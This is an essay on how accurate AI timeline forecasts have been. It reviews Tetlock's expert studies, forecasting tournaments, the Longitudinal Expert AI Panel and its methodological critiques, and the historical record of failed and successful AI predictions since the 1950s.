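Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say the project never showed that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although it is popularly summarized that way. Specialists did struggle to beat experts from other fields, and to beat simple rules such as assuming that leaders would lose office as often as they had in the past. Accuracy also fell the further ahead the experts forecast. But the main questions looked at most five years ahead, so the results couldn't show whether longer forecasts were worthless.

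Superforecasters come mainly from a later tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Most of them finished in its top 2% for accuracy in a given year, according to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and they stayed accurate over several years, which luck wouldn't explain. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives their pooled forecasts a Brier score of 0.146, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for the pooled forecasts of ordinary participants. They earned that record on carefully worded questions about world politics, most of them with near deadlines, so it doesn't show that they can forecast a technology decades ahead.

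Old long-range forecasts are hard to use as evidence because few forecasters wrote them in a form that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no probability or range, so whoever scores it has to decide whether it was close enough to count as correct.

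In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some of his forecasters a few longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score the 25-year answers. Both rounds asked which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and the 1997 round also asked which would see their borders change or lose a region to secession. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. They even beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with time as they did on the nuclear questions.

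So expertise can help with 25-year forecasts in one subject and not in another. The evidence for this is thin. Only 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, most of them finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, and only three of the countries Tetlock asked about, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. He also chose subjects in which change was rare but not unheard of, to give forecasters a fair chance. Transformative AI is a harder case because it has never happened and there is no equivalent of his list of 21 suspect countries, some of which were already running weapons programmes.

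The study also discusses an arithmetic error that matters for anyone with an AI timeline. If an event has the same chance $f$ in each year, independently of the others, its chance within $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 5% chance each year should give it a 40% chance within ten years and 72% within 25. People commonly underestimate how quickly these chances add up. The yearly chance presumably changes as the technology improves, but a forecaster who gives 5% for next year and only 10% for the next 25 years is implying that the chance is concentrated in the next couple of years.

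### Steinhardt's benchmark tournament

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on AI itself. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, published the first results:

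| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The first two results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, so the error went beyond poor central guesses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have hurt their MMLU forecast but doesn't explain the MATH one. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record and an interest in AI, which used software without that limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

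The miss looked worse because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate. A forecast's score can therefore depend heavily on the exact deadline, but anyone who thought this level was years away was still wrong.

On 17 July 2022, about two weeks after those questions closed, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reported that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would hope for. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters were roughly right on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range for the second year running.

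Steinhardt's comparison doesn't firmly support Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that machine-learning researchers, unlike superforecasters, had improved their calibration by the second year. In the first year, Steinhardt had no formal forecasts from researchers and relied on informal conversations. In the second, he had forecasts from people who had chosen to enter a contest with some money at stake. He suspects that effort and self-selection explain part of the difference. His ranking is also based on two benchmarks, and some of the forecasts he ranked were for 2024, so he had to judge them against Metaculus forecasts at the time.

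### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those 2024 forecasts were part of a much larger exercise in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for four months to forecast threats to humanity, from pandemics and nuclear war to AI. Participants first answered alone, then worked in teams. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, and that the organisers promised to award accuracy prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates.

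By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) lists the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to do:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
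| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The outcomes in the four rows aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, and multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence by counting the same development repeatedly. If the four outcomes amount to one surprise, they favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1.

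On the climate questions, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also far overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts again by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which brought their forecasts closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate. Their better scores on AI may owe something to knowledge of the subject, but a general tendency of experts to expect fast progress in their own field would have produced the same pattern.

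Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. Still, the tournament provides little support for preferring expert judgment to an extrapolated trend.

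### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't have noticeably different views on those risks from the least accurate quarter. The tournament therefore gave no sign that accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term forecasts to believe, which is the hope behind such tournaments.

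This result may mean that short-range skill has nothing to do with judgement about the distant future. It may also mean that 38 questions, most of them not about AI, measure skill too crudely to show a link, since the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The test was about risk rather than when AGI would arrive, though Epoch AI's comparison of people with short and long timelines also found little difference in accuracy.

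The tournament's AGI forecasts show how widely good forecasters can disagree. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the AI experts' was 9% and 46%. Only five AI experts answered, so one more answer could have changed their median substantially. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070. This was lower than their earlier figure for 2050, but in the follow-up AGI meant systems cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or something equally transformative.

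A good forecasting record doesn't distinguish people who expect AGI soon from those who don't. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares two groups that had both been very accurate on other subjects. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AGI, under a four-part definition, would arrive by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety used the same definition and gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also followed AI more closely. They may have known more, or people who already expect a lot from AI may be more likely to follow it, and nobody can tell which is true from the forecasts alone.

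### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike a single tournament, which captures opinion at one moment, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions about AI to the same people every month or so. The institute started it in June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. The panel began with more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their answers in writing, and the institute scores the answers it can. In the second round, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions such as how likely AI was to help solve a Millennium Prize problem (LEAP, 2025).

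Most LEAP questions have distant deadlines, but reality has already overtaken some of the forecasts.

Some 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Todd, a panelist, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and thought he was more optimistic than most. He reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

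In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The panelists answered in November and December 2025. The report acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

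The panel missed badly, but the hard section had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant five of them. When the panelists answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Going from three to five is a smaller step than the headline scores suggest. With so few problems, a model that happens to suit two or three of them can make a gain that was forecast to take years.

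Time horizons are a better test because the panelists could see a long trend. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth that the panelists expected by the end of the year had therefore already happened.

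They also forecast when this horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which is about ten months at one doubling every four months, or about 16 months at the older rate of one every 207 days. Those rates give dates between early and late 2027. The experts' median is later than even the older trend implies, so they either expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts were, the reverse of 2022.

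Not every forecast has been too low. In an AI Digest survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, although respondents again underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were forecasting only about a year ahead and had probably followed AI more closely than the average LEAP economist. Overall, broad panels have repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress. There isn't yet evidence that they underestimate changes that depend on offices, hospitals or power stations, because those outcomes will take longer to observe.

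### The panel's dates for AGI

In the same spring 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. People often quote these dates without the two conditions attached to them.

The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did most office work better than most office workers would satisfy OpenAI's definition but could still fail this one because it was a mediocre judge or diplomat. However, this definition excludes manual work, which HLMI includes.

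The dates are also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% in both groups. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If the panel ever agrees | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
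| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these numbers, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This estimate is crude, because the median answers to two separate questions may come from different people, but it is closer to what people usually mean by a median date. The same figures are also far from a forecast of business as usual, since an expert who accepts them gives a one-in-five chance of very capable AI within 13 years.

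The panelists also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, and their answers fit oddly with these dates. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to the "technology of the millennium" level, which includes agriculture, and 11% to the level above it, which includes the rise of humanity. Together, that is a 35% chance of roughly what counts as transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 20% for agreed AGI by almost the same date. Both forecasts can hold if AI can transform society without being better than people at every desk job. Many panelists presumably believe that, and readers who treat 2050 as the panel's date for transformation will misjudge its opinion by a decade or more.

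### When the panel is its own judge

LEAP relies on its panelists' later opinion because there is no agreed test for AGI. If the institute asked only for the probability of AGI, people might still disagree in 2050 about the outcome, and the institute could never score the forecasts. It can at least count the panelists' answers to see what a majority says. The 2022 tournament used a similar method but relied on one person, Nick Bostrom.

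This makes the answers harder to interpret, because each one mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who answers 80% may think there is a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, or may be sure it will arrive but doubt that 300 experts could agree on it.

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not the probability that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) raised the problem, and titotal, who had earlier found errors in the *AI 2027* model, took it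 up with the institute.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it if it didn't. This panelist would expect 9% plus 13.5%, or 22.5%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Another panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and also expects 90% to choose "rapid" if it happened but hardly anyone to choose it if it didn't. This panelist would also answer about 22.5%, despite thinking rapid progress much more likely.

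The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal thinks this fixes the description but not the data, because the question ran to more than three pages and many people probably answered a simpler one instead. One superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute replied that it needs questions it can score and that its main findings rest on many other questions. This is a fair defence, and titotal mostly accepted it. He suggests asking panelists for their own probability as well as their prediction of the panel's verdict, although only the prediction can be scored.

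Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. It had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less than that could only choose "slow", and using this scenario as the bottom of the range may have made the faster ones seem more moderate than they were.

### Probabilities for something that has never happened

In a 2024 essay about the risk of human extinction from AI, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a probability should influence policy only if it is based on evidence or a tested theory. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or tested theory to use, so they rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting probabilities as feelings expressed as numbers.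 They add that a forecaster's track record doesn't justify these probabilities, because it comes from predicting different kinds of events.

Most of these points also apply to AGI dates, but one applies less. Scoring hardly penalizes errors about very unlikely events. Somebody who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% loses, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of a point on the Brier score, so they could exaggerate tenfold for years without anybody noticing. This is a serious problem for estimates of extinction risk, but a smaller one for AGI by 2040, where the competing forecasts are 20% and 70%.

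The essay *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* similarly concludes that the 2022 tournament's long-range answers read more like an opinion poll than like predictions. The participants' behaviour fits this conclusion, since the experts and superforecasters argued for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and still ended far apart on AI. If they had disagreed because one side had missed some evidence, sharing it should have brought them closer together.

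Tetlock's 25-year results are the best available evidence that judgement can be informative without a theory. Like AI forecasters, the nuclear specialists had no formula, yet their judgements on an 11-point scale proved informative decades later. But they knew of earlier cases, and the border specialists, who did too, had no advantage over non-specialists. I doubt anyone could have said with confidence, before the results came in, which of the two subjects AI would resemble, and AGI forecasting is in roughly that position now.

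The other reply is that governments and companies act on some expectation about AI whether or not anyone writes it down, and putting a number on it at least makes clear where two people differ. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends the tournament in this way, saying that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong but that their figures give people a starting point for debate. This is a good reason to collect probabilities, but not to treat a panel's median as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to confident scepticism, since it would undermine a 2% forecast of AGI by 2035 as much as an 80% one.

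### Forecasters who read one another

80,000 Hours notes that company heads, researchers, Metaculus users and superforecasters have all moved towards earlier dates. How strongly their agreement supports those dates depends on how independently the groups formed their forecasts.

Forecasts in the 2022 tournament weren't very independent of other forecasts, as the teams' written reasons show, many of which Hadshar reproduces. One team cited the Metaculus forecast, Cotra's biological anchors, the AI Impacts survey and Ray Kurzweil, and suggested deferring somewhat to people who had thought about the question for so long. It also quoted Karnofsky's overall estimate, which draws on an expert survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors, so the team drew on Cotra's work at least twice. Another team cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the opposite view. Steinhardt found a participant who had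 read the first-year results of his contest and took them as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

The forecasts also share contributors. Eli Lifland published forecasts for Steinhardt's questions, helped lead Samotsvety and then worked on the *AI 2027* model, so the three are not fully independent evidence for short timelines.

Statisticians have a simple formula for what this costs. If $N$ forecasters each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

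$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 300 forecasts cuts the error variance to 1/300 of a single forecaster's. If the errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.2, the average of 300 is only about as accurate as that of five independent forecasters, and at 0.5 it is about as accurate as that of two. Recruiting another thousand changes almost nothing, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Nobody can measure $\rho$ for AGI dates until there is an outcome, but LEAP's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were all in the same direction, which is consistent with a high correlation.

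If Cotra's argument is good, a forecaster who ignores it will do worse, and a group that adopts it may become more accurate while its members become less independent. It is therefore a mistake to count the group's adoption of the argument as new confirmation of it. Tetlock and colleagues make a related point about averaging forecasts, which works well when forecasters share the same information and differ only through random error. When they have different information, a good method has to give more weight to what each of them adds.

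Much of the relevant information isn't public. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament said he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before everyone else. The other forecasters could not have learned the score by pooling their opinions.

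## The record of AI predictions before 2020

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed, so the predictions can be scored, unlike the AGI forecasts of today's panels, which can't be scored yet. Sceptics often cite the failed predictions as a reason to dismiss newer forecasts.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Three predictions appear in almost every account. In one, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ..." People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

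In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT was "convinced" that within a generation machines would take over most kinds of intellectual work, and wrote that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

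All three were wrong, to different degrees. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 55%, his Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. A single miss at those odds is almost no evidence of overconfidence. He was bolder elsewhere. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years. Simon gave no probability, but if he was certain, his score is 1.

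Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This reading seems generous, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people can have one even if machines can do every job. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and his claim about what they could do was false.

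A fourth prediction is more dramatic but much less reliably sourced. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. It quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this at the time and later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

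Minsky's denial isn't conclusive either. He said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that AI might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981. Nobody can now establish what he told Darrach, so the quotation shouldn't count in any tally of predictions.

### Predictions of what AI could not do

The sceptics of the time have a mixed record too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, because the elements of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. Computers now translate routinely. Taube also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, although he admitted that some programs had learned to play draughts.

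The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report for RAND that AI had nearly reached its limit. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who has studied old AI predictions, presents him as the opposite of the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, who expected a few months' work to produce something close to AGI. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods, so some of his claims are far too strong if read literally.

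Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best predictions. In 1961 he noted that computers were poor at pattern recognition and judgement. He suggested that these tasks might need a new kind of machine, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect simulating the brain's neurons to produce spectacular results within a decade or two. He thought machines that outsmarted people were a long way off, but he didn't call them impossible.

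*Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar pattern across technology. Informed people usually underestimate what will become possible, while futurists judge what is possible better but expect it too soon. This claim rests on the author's impressions from reading old predictions, and nobody has tallied the predictions to check it. It does fit the early history of AI, in which predictions of "never" and predictions of "within twenty years" both did badly.

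### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser thinks excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the usual story exaggerates the excitement even in that period. Most early publications on AI gave no dates. He suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

The optimists also met resistance from outside the field. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of early AI programs. McCarthy objected that this picture was almost completely false, but Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted." Minsky later said it was possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also bet that the 704 could learn to read print faster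 than a person, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it.

The best evidence of what researchers in general believed is Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
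| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

Most predictions in Michie's survey were too early, since 59% of respondents named a period that has now ended. But only about a quarter gave a timetable close to Simon's, and the largest group may still be right. The survey was taken near the end of the excitement about AI, when the difficulties had begun to show, so a poll in 1962 might have found worse forecasts. Michie also does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

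Investment in AI boomed again in the early 1980s. Many accounts treat this as a second wave of failed predictions of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The research behind the best-known collection of predictions found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computing power, and two were by Moravec. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations.

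### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the most cited study of AI predictions, used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something like it.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% probability, or the median expert's answer when the source was a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. In *AI timeline prediction data* he mentions having to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range, which gives 15 years, or an end date, which gives 30. He also included his own 2007 prediction of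 AI in 2207, which he no longer defends.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Still, 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, which many people have since cited as proof that expertise is worthless in predicting AI.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether each person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible method. Both accept this. As a result, some people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a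 non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who had quoted Minsky, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then compared the groups by occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with the people working on AGI expecting it soonest. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. The people working on AGI may have known more than the others, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed.

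The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted a cleaned version with 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People with different contacts might have collected different forecasts, and Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from the patterns in this collection.

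### Within a lifetime, and always thirty years away

According to the "Maes–Garreau law", which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly named in 2007, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. *AI timeline predictions*, which discusses the same data, explains that they assumed everyone would live to 80, or to their age when they made the prediction if they were already older.

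The data give the law very little support. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and about 18% would land there by chance if predictions were spread evenly over the 30 years before and after it. Some would also land there because of age alone, since a 60-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years appears to follow the law whatever their motive. The data don't rule out the weaker claim that people like to predict that AI will arrive within their lifetimes, but this would be hard to distinguish from expecting AI fairly soon.

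The record partly fits the joke that AI is always thirty years away, although the most common distance is closer to twenty. Even so, almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16–25-year range. Armstrong and Sotala found the same cluster among 15 predictions that had already failed and regarded this as a warning about the newer ones. The resemblance is partly due to timing, because a prediction from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it looked no more than about 20 years ahead. The distance has also shrunk recently, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in late 2024 in AI Impacts' surveys.

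Always forecasting AGI the same number of years ahead isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast 20 years ahead, no matter how many years pass without it. They would also have given a 21% chance that AGI would not arrive in the 45 years between Minsky's prediction and Armstrong and Sotala's study. The early optimists were wrong less about the distance than about how confident they could be in it.

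### Scoring the futurists

No forecast of human-level AI has yet come true, so some researchers have checked the accuracy of other long-range technology forecasts. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports on a study he commissioned from Arb Research, a small consultancy, of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all of which looked at least 30 years ahead.

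| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving these out | Right, counting these as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and cars would hover a foot or two above the ground. Of the predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but far from hopeless.

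A much harsher grader started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and marked their predictions exactly as written. Among the futurists whose predictions were precise enough to score, the best got only 10% right. Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%, on a list that his business partner had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy. Volunteers marked a different set, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Of the predictions they could decide, they judged about a quarter to be at least weakly true.

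Strictness about near misses explains some of this, but the table shows that it lowers the novelists' scores by no more than nine points. The choice of what to count as a prediction matters more. Arb accepted some vague statements and some trends that were already under way, which the harsher grader would have thrown out. The two graders also scored different people. Kurzweil predicted particular products for particular years because he thought nearly everything would improve exponentially, and a detailed claim can fail in more ways than a broad one. Arb's marks can also be disputed as too harsh. A reader of Karnofsky's post complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, even though people reached space in 1961.

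There is also no baseline for judging whether 44% is impressive. Open Philanthropy found that past forecasting exercises seldom allow comparison with a simple rule. The judgment depends partly on how sure the forecaster was. *The Year 2000*, a celebrated book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was right about 45% of the time. If they considered each forecast about 90% likely, as Muehlhauser thinks, their average Brier score was about 0.45. Stating 45% each time would have improved it to about 0.25.

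Karnofsky thinks AI forecasts deserve more trust than the novelists' passing predictions, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on the arguments, practised calibration and stated probabilities. This extra work should help, but a probability is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on, and much of what goes into timeline models is still one person's guess.

### What an archive of failures can show

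The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists dated forecasts, starting with Simon and Newell's in 1958, and labels each one "falsified" or "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so readers can't use it to calculate an error rate. The list would look the same whether twenty failures came from 25 predictions or from 500.

The archive's entries are also tilted towards failure. It prints the disputed 1970 Minsky quotation without a caveat, and its version of his 1967 quotation omits the words "I am convinced, few compartments of intellect" and what follows them. It marks Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years as wrong because the number of radiologists has grown. That growth would refute a forecast about employment, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists.

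Famous predictions are also a selected sample. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases, which helps show how such arguments go wrong but not how often. Measuring how often requires scoring a complete set of predictions. Levermore (2023) did this for the milestones that AI researchers had forecast in 2016, and found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

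Even a complete collection of AGI predictions would be little help in judging forecasters' skill. Until AGI is built, predictions that it would arrive by a date now past will have a 100% failure rate, and predictions of "not yet" will all be correct. This would be true even the day before AGI arrived, however good the forecasters were.

### Old failures and new evidence

Suppose a sceptic treats Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failures as a fair record. Laplace's rule then gives the next such prediction a 1 in 17 chance of success, or odds of 1 to 16. The past failures are a reason to start with a low probability, but how far it should then move depends on the new evidence. If the sceptic thinks recent progress is ten times as likely if the prediction is right as if it's wrong, the odds become 10 to 16, or a 38% chance.

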